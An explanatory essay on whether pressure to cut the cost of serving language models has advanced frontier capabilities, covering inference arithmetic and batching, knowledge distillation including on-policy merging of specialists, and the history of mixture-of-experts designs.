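# Has pressure to cut the cost of serving AI models advanced the frontier?

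## What does it cost to run a language model, and what would count as a gain at the frontier?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. The model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, of which there are billions and, in some of the largest models, a trillion or more. To produce a token, a computer uses those numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the output, often by the token, and pay for the chips and electricity used to produce it.

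That expense gives engineers a strong reason to make answers cheaper, and they have found many ways to do it. Some of these methods are now used in frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given date. It is less clear whether commercial pressure to cut costs helped make those models more capable or mostly made existing capabilities cheaper.

### Paying once and paying every time

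Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to bring the predictions closer to the actual text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model generates attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, or serving.

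Training a model is a one-time cost, while inference costs money with every answer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts cumulative inference costs about equal to the initial training costs, and in some cases above them.

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference takes about 2, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* credits the training rule to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind on how performance grows with computation. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains both rules. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter to calculate how that parameter contributed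 to the error and 2 more to pass the error down to the layer below, bringing the total to 6.

The rules ignore attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but for a large model the omission hardly matters until the text reaches tens of thousands of tokens.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, and running M tokens through it takes 2NM, so the two are equal when M is three times D, whatever the model's size. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used as much compute for serving as for training once it has processed 30 trillion. Thirty trillion tokens is no longer a large number, since China alone was processing more than 140 trillion a day across all models by March 2026, according to official figures cited in *Token-Operations-Oriented Inference Optimization Techniques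 for Large Models* (2026).

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Counting FLOP understates the cost of inference because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. How much they wait depends on which of the two phases of inference they are running.

The first phase, prefill, handles the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them in parallel. It fetches a block of parameters from memory once and uses it on thousands of tokens before fetching the next, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. The chip also stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

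The next phase, decode, produces the answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to run the whole model once per token. Each run fetches all the parameters from memory but does very little computation with them, so memory speed determines how fast decode goes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the computation at roughly one to two FLOP per byte fetched.

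A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 GB of memory. It can be timed on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip that newer chips have overtaken but that SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* still treats as the baseline for comparison. NVIDIA rates the chip's memory at 3.35 TB per second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token comes to 140 billion FLOP, which takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. With one user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99% of the time it takes to generate each token. A prompt of 8,000 tokens needs a little over half a second of arithmetic, but still only about 21 milliseconds of reading.

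Since the parameters are the same for all users, a provider can read them once and use them to compute many users' next tokens, which is called batching. Erdil models the time for one step as either the reading time or the arithmetic time, whichever is longer. Reading time does not depend on the number of users, while arithmetic time grows in proportion to it. The table applies this formula to the example, using Erdil's assumption that a chip rents for $2 an hour.

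| Users served together | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 48 | $11.61 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 48 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 48 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 47 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 | $0.04 |

Up to about 300 simultaneous users, adding another costs almost nothing and doesn't make anyone wait longer. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory, so adding users slows everyone down without lowering the cost per user.

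These figures are ideal, and the first reason real ones are worse is the KV cache. Users in a batch share the parameters, but each has a separate cache, so batching doesn't spread out the time spent reading caches. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time for a decode step as the size of the parameters plus the cache, divided by the memory's speed. The cache also takes up memory. In one model of roughly the size in the example, 8,000 tokens of context need about 8 GB, and the chip has only 10 GB left after the parameters, so one user could nearly fill it. Providers therefore spread a model over several chips and look for ways to shrink the cache. In Erdil's fuller calculation, which includes caches and communication delays between chips, a 70-billion-parameter model serving 136 requests at once on seven H100s costs $0.27 per million tokens, assuming a small helper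 model drafts tokens ahead of the main one.

The same pattern holds on newer equipment. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) with a trillion parameters at half a byte each, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The rack can in principle read all 500 GB of parameters in under a millisecond. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, total output keeps rising until about 870 people share the rack. With 25,000-token prompts, it stops rising at about 130 people. When Epoch AI fitted its formulas to measured runs, the hardware reached only about 30% of its rated memory speed, so memory limits output even more in practice than the rated speed implies.

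The two-phase rule has exceptions. *SPAD*, a 2025 proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports simulations in which memory speed limits the processing of very short prompts and arithmetic limits decode with very large batches, much as the last row of the table suggests.

Most of the techniques in dispute attack some part of this sum:

- Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which cuts the number of parameters.
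- Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, so there are fewer bytes to fetch.
- Mixture-of-experts sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, which cuts the arithmetic per token.
- Other methods shrink the cache or get more than one token out of each pass.

How much a technique helps training depends on which part of the serving cost it reduces. Pretraining resembles prefill because the whole text is available from the start and can be processed in parallel. A method that saves arithmetic can therefore help pretraining as much as serving, while one that only reduces memory access will help pretraining much less, however much it lowers the cost of an answer. Reinforcement learning is a mixed case, since the model has to generate its rollouts token by token, as it would for a customer.

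### Cheaper copies or better models?

On one view, making models cheaper to serve in products also helps labs build more capable ones. A lab that can run a model with less memory and arithmetic can use the savings to train a bigger model, generate more rollouts, or allow more thinking time (the computation a model spends on reasoning tokens before it answers). Gschwind (2025) comes close to this position in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*. He says that work on inference aimed at cutting costs until very recently, but that reinforcement learning now depends on efficient inference, and computing for longer when answering has become a way to get better results. He also observes that designers now consider serving cost before they train a model. If so, lessons from serving one model can shape the design of the next from the beginning.

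The rival view is that these savings only make existing capabilities cheaper. Customers may value that enormously, but paying a tenth as much for last year's ability does not move the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, which is at least compatible with this view. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of chips would push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models, which would soon match today's best. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes catch-up progress, which means reaching an existing capability with less training computation, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up could be very fast while the frontier moved slowly, or while it moved mainly because budgets grew.

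For training methods, the two views conflict less than they seem to. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets anyone who keeps spending the same amount reach a higher level. The same improvement produces both effects, so a cheaper way to match an old model is also a way to build a better one, if there is still room to improve.

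The algebra is simple. Let f(C) be the performance that a lab gets from C FLOP of training with the old method. Suppose a new method reaches every level of performance with k times less computation. Then C FLOP now achieve what kC achieved before:

f_new(C) = f(kC)

If a method cuts the compute needed for training to a third, a lab with 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "effective compute" for this product of efficiency and compute. The formula assumes that the efficiency multiplier, k, is the same for small and large training runs, but there is evidence that it is not for some important methods. A gain measured on small models may therefore be a poor guide to the gain at the frontier.

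A saving confined to serving does not change f, because the same training budget still buys the same model. The lab could move the money it saves into training, but the gain from doing so is limited. If a lab splits its computation evenly between training and serving, and serving becomes four times cheaper while traffic stays the same, serving shrinks to an eighth of the original total and three eighths become free for training. Training computation then rises by a factor of 1.75. If training had become four times cheaper instead, the factor would have been 4. Even if serving cost nothing, this lab could only double its training budget, and it could do so only once.

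Traffic is also unlikely to stay the same. Demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's rough indicators, and cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. New customers may use up the saving before any of it goes to training. They also bring in revenue, which can pay for more training, but then the technique has helped the frontier by bringing in money, and money from any other source would have helped just as much.

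A serving method can affect capability more directly through rollouts and thinking time. If it makes rollouts cheaper, it cuts part of the cost of training, and the algebra above applies to that part. If it makes reasoning tokens cheaper, the same model can do more work on a hard problem for the same price. The size of each effect has to be measured, and it will differ between techniques.

### Four tests

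To credit the pressure of serving costs with an advance at the frontier, one needs an answer to each of these questions:

1. Was the cost of serving the motive? The best evidence is what the inventors wrote at the time. A technique that predates any mass market for language models needs some other explanation for its origin, even if serving explains its later spread.
2. Did the technique enter the strongest models? A method that only ever appears in the budget version of a product has not touched the frontier. Companies publish little about the design of their closed models, so much of the evidence has to come from open-weight ones.
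3. Did it raise what those models could do for a given budget? The budget may be for training or for each answer. A comparison with and without the technique, at equal cost, tells us far more than the fact that a leading model uses it.
4. Would it have come anyway? Researchers with no customers would still have wanted to train larger models on the chips they had.

The last question is the hardest, and its answer can override a yes to the other three. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook from Google DeepMind, that promising designs routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale, or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. They mean training as well as serving. A laboratory that never sold a token would face the same limits on arithmetic and memory, and would have its own reasons to look for ways around them.

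## Has distillation raised the best models or only copied them?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It has the clearest link to serving costs of the techniques in dispute, because the student is usually smaller. It is also the easiest to dismiss as copying, because a student that imitates its teacher seems unable to surpass it.

### A method for getting models into products

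The idea of distillation is older than the market for language models. In 2006, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published a way to compress ensembles, which are groups of models that make a prediction jointly. The best ensembles of the time contained hundreds or thousands of models, so they took too much storage and time for companies with huge volumes of data, such as Google, and for small devices such as PDAs and hearing aids. The three researchers built smaller, faster models that did the same job, usually with little loss of accuracy.

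Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who were working at Google, gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They also wanted to reduce serving costs, although the product they had in mind was speech recognition. They pointed out that training can use a huge amount of computation and need not run in real time, while a product with many users has strict limits on delay and computing power.

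Their method makes use of a model's wrong answers. A trained model gives some probability to every possible answer, and the relative sizes of the small probabilities carry information. Suppose a teacher has to continue "She poured the tea into a", and its raw scores, called logits, are 8 for "cup", 4 for "glass" and 0 for "shoe". The model turns logits z into probabilities p with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

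where T, the temperature, is normally 1. At that setting "cup" gets 98.2%, "glass" 1.8% and "shoe" 0.03%. "Glass" is about 55 times as likely as "shoe", which is worth knowing, but both numbers are so small that they would barely affect the student's training. Raising T to 4 changes the probabilities to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Hinton and colleagues call these soft targets. An ordinary training example is a hard target, with 100% for the correct word and nothing for any other.

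The training program compares the student's probabilities, q, with the teacher's, p, by computing the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, which is lowest when the two sets match. The table gives this loss for three possible students at a temperature of 4.

| Student | cup | glass | shoe | Loss on soft targets | Loss on the correct word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the teacher | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 | 0.41 |
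| A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.96 | 0.69 |

With a hard target, A and B have the same loss because both give "cup" 50%. With soft targets, B has the higher loss because it ranks "shoe" above "glass". Each example therefore corrects the student on many answers at once, so the student can often learn from much less data.

The full loss combines both kinds of target, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

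L = w · T² · (cross-entropy with the soft targets, at temperature T) + (1 − w) · (cross-entropy with the correct answer, at temperature 1)

The factor T² offsets the weaker effect that soft targets have on the student's parameters at higher temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the correct answer than on the soft targets.

In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit, it made 74. In a further experiment, the smaller network's training data contained no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single number that made it too reluctant to answer "3" was corrected.

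The speech experiment was closer to a product. The team trained ten copies of a network much like the one behind Android's voice search, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. A single network trained normally classified 58.9% of the short slices of sound correctly and got 10.9% of words wrong. The ensemble reached 61.1% and 10.7%. A single network distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8% and 10.7%, and took a tenth of the computation to run. Distillation gave Google a better recogniser than ordinary training did at the same size, though the ensemble still classified slightly more slices correctly.

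### Paying for the teacher

To distil a language model, engineers run one model, the teacher, over a text and train another, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large controlled study at Apple, tested this method with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. The Apple researchers, too, wanted small models because large ones cost so much to run.

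"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that ordinary pretraining always catches up with distillation, given enough data or computation. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's training budget stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has some further use. If a lab has to train a teacher for just one student, that student always ends up worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the whole budget.

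The teacher can account for most of the compute used in distillation. Suppose a student with 3 billion parameters is trained on a trillion tokens of text, using a teacher with 30 billion parameters that was trained on 600 billion tokens. By the rules of thumb for training and inference, training the student takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, running the teacher over the student's text takes 6 × 10²², and training the teacher takes 10.8 × 10²². The total is about ten times the compute for the student alone, enough to train the student directly on ten trillion tokens. A company that already sells access to the teacher can leave out the compute for training it, which is the largest item. It can also store the teacher's predictions and use them for several students, which spreads the compute for running the teacher.

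Busbridge and colleagues found that, past a certain point, a stronger teacher produces a weaker student, because the student can no longer model what the teacher is doing. They call this the capacity gap. In some of their runs a student beat its teacher, but a lab with plenty of data could do at least as well by training the student directly.

All this supports the view that distillation makes cheaper copies, at least in pretraining. A lab's largest model has no better teacher to learn from, and building one just for that purpose would waste computation. Distillation can fill out the range of products below the flagship, though benchmark scores may overstate how capable those models are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives distillation as one reason why the cost of a fixed capability falls so fast, but adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle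 and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

Distillation can copy reasoning ability very well. In its R1 report of January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. With reinforcement learning applied directly, the model solved 47% of the problems on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on solutions written by R1, which is far larger, it solved 72.6%. But DeepSeek first had to train R1 by reinforcement learning, and the new ability came from that training.

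### Small models that beat an earlier flagship

At least one small model has beaten its maker's previous best model, which should not happen if small models are only ever inferior copies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Flash-Base, which uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, with the older V3.2-Base, which uses 37 billion of 671 billion. V4-Flash-Base needs about a third of the arithmetic per token, yet it scores higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks and ties on one.

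DeepSeek attributes this to a better architecture, better data and improvements in training, and doesn't credit distillation. These are also base models, which have only been through pretraining, and DeepSeek mainly uses distillation after that stage.

The same improvements went into a larger model, V4-Pro-Base, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the old flagship scored 28.3, the small new model 30.1 and the large new model 55.2. This matches the pattern Pilz, Heim and Brown describe, in which the same better methods make the old level of performance cheaper and also raise the highest level. So a small model may overtake last year's flagship simply because training has improved at every size.

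Facts seem harder to fit into a small model than skills are. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reports in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that its 309-billion-parameter base model scored 30.8 on a test of repairing real software, against 28.2 for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Xiaomi's model scored only 20.6 on factual questions, against Kimi K2's 35.3, which Xiaomi attributes to its model's limited number of parameters.

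These are all open-weight models. Closed labs sell small models too, but outsiders can't work out what distillation contributed to them.

### Merging specialists into one model

Distillation has a better claim to have moved the frontier when the student is no smaller than the teacher. The reason lies in how labs now use reinforcement learning. They train mathematics with answers that a program can check, coding with software that the model has to get working, and instruction-following with written grading criteria. Each method works well in its own area, but combining them is difficult. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a see-saw effect in which the signals from different tasks interfere when they share one training run, and the result falls short of what separate runs achieve. A model trained on the tasks one after another can lose earlier skills as it gains later ones.

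The way round this is to train a separate specialist for each area and distil them into one general model. An early hint of this approach came in 2015, when Hinton and colleagues trained copies of a general network, each to separate a group of easily confused categories, such as types of bridge. Google had a set of 100 million labelled images, and its existing network had already been training on them for about six months. They used specialists because a full ensemble would have taken years to train.

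DeepSeek made its first move in this direction with language models in 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company distilled reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series into its general-purpose model V3, while keeping control of the style and length of V3's answers. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a broader procedure:

1. Starting from one pretrained model, DeepSeek trains a specialist for each area with large-scale reinforcement learning. The areas include mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, and several kinds of agent work, in which the model uses tools over many steps.
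2. Each specialist generates training data in its own area.
3. DeepSeek trains a single general model on all of this data.
4. The general model then goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent work and human preferences together.

After step 3 the general model was only marginally worse than the specialists in their own fields, and step 4 effectively closed the gap.

Step 3 has a known weakness. The student trains only on text that specialists wrote. When it writes for itself, it will sooner or later make a mistake that no specialist would have made, and it then has to continue from a position that never came up in training. Researchers call this exposure bias. On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student do the writing:

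1. The student generates a rollout.
2. The training program sends the rollout to the specialist in that area.
3. The specialist processes the text and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
4. The program compares those probabilities with the student's own and adjusts the student's parameters.

The comparison in step 4 gives each token y_t a score:

A_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t)

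If the student gave a token a 30% probability and the teacher gives it 90%, the score is +1.10, and the program makes that token more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it only 5%, the score is −2.30, and the program makes it less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single score to a whole rollout, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long, without identifying which steps led to that score.

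The teacher adds little time to distillation because it needs only prefill, the fast phase of serving a model. The student writes all the text, so it does the slow decoding. Ma and colleagues ran their teachers as separate services alongside the student and measured almost no added time.

They also compared this method with the alternatives, using Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B and specialists in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. The student and its specialists were all the same size. The table shows average scores across the three areas, on a scale where 0 is the student's level before merging and 1 is the specialist's level in each area.

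| Way of combining the skills | Score |
|---|---|
| Average the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, one area after another | 0.78 |
| Train on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Add up each specialist's changes to the parameters | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on all areas mixed | 0.88 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.94 |

This comparison is close to ideal because the starting model and size are the same throughout, but the amount of training differs. On-policy distillation needed only about 25,000 to 30,000 samples to level off in two of the areas, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 per area for mixed reinforcement learning. That leaves out the training of the specialists, which took another 150,000 to 175,000 sequences each. As in the Apple study, the method looks much more efficient if someone else has already trained the teachers.

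One experiment separates merging from compression. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist, which was derived from the same model as the student, with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The larger model was a much less useful teacher. With it, the student scored 45.6% on AIME 2025, about the same as before any distillation, compared with 51.5% with the specialist. On AIME 2026, the student ended below its starting point. With a different version of the loss, its mathematics score fell below 1%. The larger model's probabilities were initially about five times further from the student's than the specialist's had been, so the student often wrote text to which the larger model assigned low probability and got little useful guidance.

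The merged model can also be the starting point for another round of training. When the researchers used it to train new specialists in mathematics and instruction-following, these reached 1.03 on the same scale, slightly above the first set. Merging them produced a student at 0.99, up from 0.94. This is one experiment with a modest gain, but it is the best evidence that distillation can contribute to successive improvements. The new ability still comes from reinforcement learning, but distillation lets a lab combine the specialists' gains and build on them in the next round.

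### What happened in the strongest open models

Xiaomi used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores for the student before and after merging, and for the best teacher on each test. The final student beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks, mostly by small margins, such as 94.1 to 93.9 on AIME 2025 and 84.4 to 82.6 on another mathematics competition. It scored well below the best teacher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, at 45.4 to 51.7.

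Those wins are weaker evidence than they look. By default, Xiaomi adds a second term to each token's score:

A_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t) + α · A_outcome

The last term, weighted by α, is an ordinary reinforcement-learning reward for getting the task right. The student therefore learns from its own attempts as well as from its teachers, which may explain how it surpassed them. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same term in the later MiMo-V2.5 as a way to keep the student from being limited by any single teacher's ability.

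Zhipu, another Chinese developer, trained its model GLM-5 in several stages of reinforcement learning and found that later stages eroded earlier skills. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final round of on-policy distillation meant to recover those skills quickly. The teachers are saved versions of the model itself from the end of each earlier stage, and the process doesn't make the model smaller or cheaper to run.

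DeepSeek went furthest with V4, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning of V3.2 with on-policy distillation to merge more than ten specialists. The score A_t uses only the token that the student picked, which makes training noisy and sometimes unstable, so DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every one of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Storing all those probabilities for every position and every teacher would be impractical. The system instead stores the teacher's final hidden state at each position, a much smaller set of numbers from which it recomputes the probabilities when needed.

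The resulting models were among the strongest open-weight ones at their release. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro was rated 3,206 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, against 3,168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 37.7, well behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.4. V4-Flash beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on mathematics and coding problems. It had been through distillation by then, which may explain some of its lead.

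Merging models by distillation has spread quickly. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples, and *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes a lightweight engineering model merged from four specialists. So the method has reached the leading open-weight models, but whether the leading closed ones use it is not public.

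The evidence is mixed on how much on-policy distillation itself contributes, despite its popularity. Some recent results suggest that simpler methods come close. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed teacher answers did as well as the on-policy method, and merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gain. The paper's own merge of text and image specialists closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation began. But it also cites work in which a plain merge of text specialists closed less than half the gap, and on-policy distillation beat parameter averaging for video.

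If those simpler methods still work on the largest models, the important step was training specialists separately, and distillation is one of several ways to combine them. The frontier would then have been worse off without distillation, but probably not by much. The table from Ma and colleagues supports this, because adding up the specialists' parameter changes reached 0.86 with hardly any computation.

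Serving costs still give companies a reason to merge specialist models into one. A provider could keep ten specialists and send each request to the right one, but each would need its own memory and its own batch of requests, so the provider would lose much of the saving from sharing parameters. A lab without customers would also have reasons to merge them. A hard problem can require mathematics, code and web search in a single answer, and a lab training better specialists will want to start from a model that can already do all three.

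## Was mixture-of-experts built to cut serving costs?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model also contains specialists, but they are parts of a single network, and nobody assigns them a subject. The design reduces the computation needed for each token. The researchers who developed it mostly wrote that they wanted larger models than they could otherwise afford to train, rather than savings on serving, and several of them saw serving as the design's weak point.

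### How the router chooses

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token in a layer goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

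The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x, and the layer handles it in four steps:

1. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights, which gives each expert i a score, h_i.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities, p_i, with the formula given for logits in the previous section, at a temperature of 1.
3. It keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and ignores the rest. This is top-k selection.
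4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs E_i(x), weighted by the probabilities:

y = Σ_{i in top k} p_i(x) · E_i(x)

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With k = 2, the layer runs the first two and returns 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Some versions rescale the two weights to add up to 1. The next token may go to different experts, and each layer has its own router and experts.

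An MoE model uses only the experts that the router selects for each token. Its total parameters therefore determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes.

Without correction, the router soon sends almost all tokens to a few experts, because an expert that gets more tokens early on learns faster and the router then sends it even more. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues measured this effect at Google in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). In an uncorrected model, the busiest expert received almost 18 times the average load. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 39.8, against about 35.6 for models with a correction.

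The usual correction is an extra term in the training loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, use this one:

balance loss = α · N · Σ_i f_i · P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gave that expert, and α is a small constant. If four experts are used evenly, the term equals α. If every token goes to one expert with an average probability of 70%, it rises to 2.8α. The training program can't adjust f_i directly, because it is calculated by counting tokens, but it can lower the probabilities of overused experts. Fedus and colleagues also cap the number of tokens each expert processes per batch, and tokens above the cap skip the experts in that layer.

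### What the inventors wanted

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, long before companies charged for generated text by the token. They wanted to divide a task among small networks that would each learn to handle some of the cases, not to save computation. Early mixtures generally didn't save any, because the router gave every expert some weight, so all of them had to run. According to Shazeer and colleagues, it was only in 2013 that Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever used mixtures as layers inside a larger network and suggested, in their conclusion, running only some of the experts.

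Shazeer and colleagues made that work on a large scale. They reasoned that the number of parameters limits how much a network can absorb, but that adding parameters to a dense network makes it more expensive to train. Two of them, Hinton and Dean, had helped name distillation two years earlier with the cost of a product in mind. This time the stated goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. On a standard test of predicting news text, a model with 4,096 experts, four of them active, had 24% lower perplexity than models that did the same amount of arithmetic per word. On a larger set of news articles, results improved up to 65,536 experts and got worse beyond that.

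Cheaper answers were a by-product of the design, and the paper doesn't present them as the reason for it. The team's English-to-French translator did 40% as much arithmetic per word as Google's existing system and produced better translations.

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) built a 600-billion-parameter MoE model that translated 100 languages into English. They mention efficient inference in passing but emphasise the cost of training. The model took four days and 22 core-years to train, where a core-year is one core of a Google TPU chip running for a year. Their best dense model had only 2.3 billion parameters and translated less well, yet it took six weeks and 235.5 core-years.

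A year later, Fedus and colleagues hypothesized that adding parameters improves a model even if the arithmetic per example stays the same. They simplified the router to choose a single expert and reached a given quality up to seven times faster than with a dense model using the same computing resources. They called deploying such huge models "inconvenient", so they distilled them into small dense ones, which preserved about 30% of the quality gain with a twentieth of the parameters. Distillation removed the experts before serving, which suggests that they were not there to make serving cheaper.

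With GLaM, a Google language model of 1.2 trillion parameters, serving costs became part of the comparison. Du, Huang and colleagues report in *GLaM* (2021) that training the model used 456 MWh of energy, compared with 1,287 MWh for OpenAI's GPT-3, and that inference took half as much arithmetic per token. GLaM also scored higher on average across 29 tests. However, the energy figure is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts. GLaM did half as much arithmetic per token on about twice as many tokens, so its training took about as much arithmetic as GPT-3's, and most of the energy saving must have come from newer chips and better software. A fairer comparison uses an earlier version of GLaM, trained on 280 billion tokens, which matched or slightly beat GPT-3 with about half the training arithmetic.

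Du and colleagues chose two experts per token as a compromise between accuracy and the cost of training and serving. They also warned that the extra parameters need more devices, which raises the cost of serving, especially when traffic is low.

At Microsoft, Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSpeed-MoE*, set out to make mixture-of-experts (MoE) models faster and cheaper to serve. They had trained an MoE model with 52 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, that matched the quality of a dense model with 6.7 billion. Training was five times cheaper, but the MoE model needed about eight times as much memory. They considered fast inference an unsolved problem that kept people from using such models. So they put more experts in the later layers, where they helped most, and fewer in the earlier ones, distilled the model into a shallower one, and wrote new software to run it.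 They report inference up to nine times cheaper than with dense models of equal quality. This is the clearest case of serving costs motivating work on MoE, but the work aimed to fix a problem with a design that already existed because it made training cheaper.

One of their changes did spread to later models. Sending each token to two experts improves quality but doubles the communication between chips. Rajbhandari and colleagues instead sent every token through one fixed network and one chosen expert, which worked as well and trained over 10% faster. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) credit them with the prototype of this fixed network, now called a shared expert. DeepSeek used shared experts for a different reason. If a shared expert learns what all tokens need, the other experts don't each have to learn it.

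The DeepSeek team also split each expert into several smaller ones and activated more of them. Choosing two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. If each expert is cut into four, a token uses 8 of 64, which allows 4.4 billion combinations for the same amount of computation. The resulting 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's dense LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the computation. Dai and colleagues describe MoE as a way to control computing costs while adding parameters, but they also note that their model fits on a single 40 GB chip, so they had thought about the people who would run it.

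### When a crowd makes it cheap

Mixture-of-experts models are awkward to serve because batching saves less than it does with a dense model. Two users share an expert only if the router sends both their tokens to it. If a batch has b tokens and each uses k of n experts, an expert receives only about kb/n of them. Shazeer and colleagues called this the shrinking batch problem.

Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 8. The probability that a token misses a particular expert is 1 − 8/256, or 96.9%. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, the share of experts that at least one of b tokens will need is

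1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

One token uses about 3% of the experts in a layer, 32 tokens use 64%, and 100 tokens use 96%. With 100 users, the chip has to read nearly the whole layer from memory, even though each expert processes only about three tokens. All the experts have to stay in memory regardless of the number of users, because the next token could use any of them.

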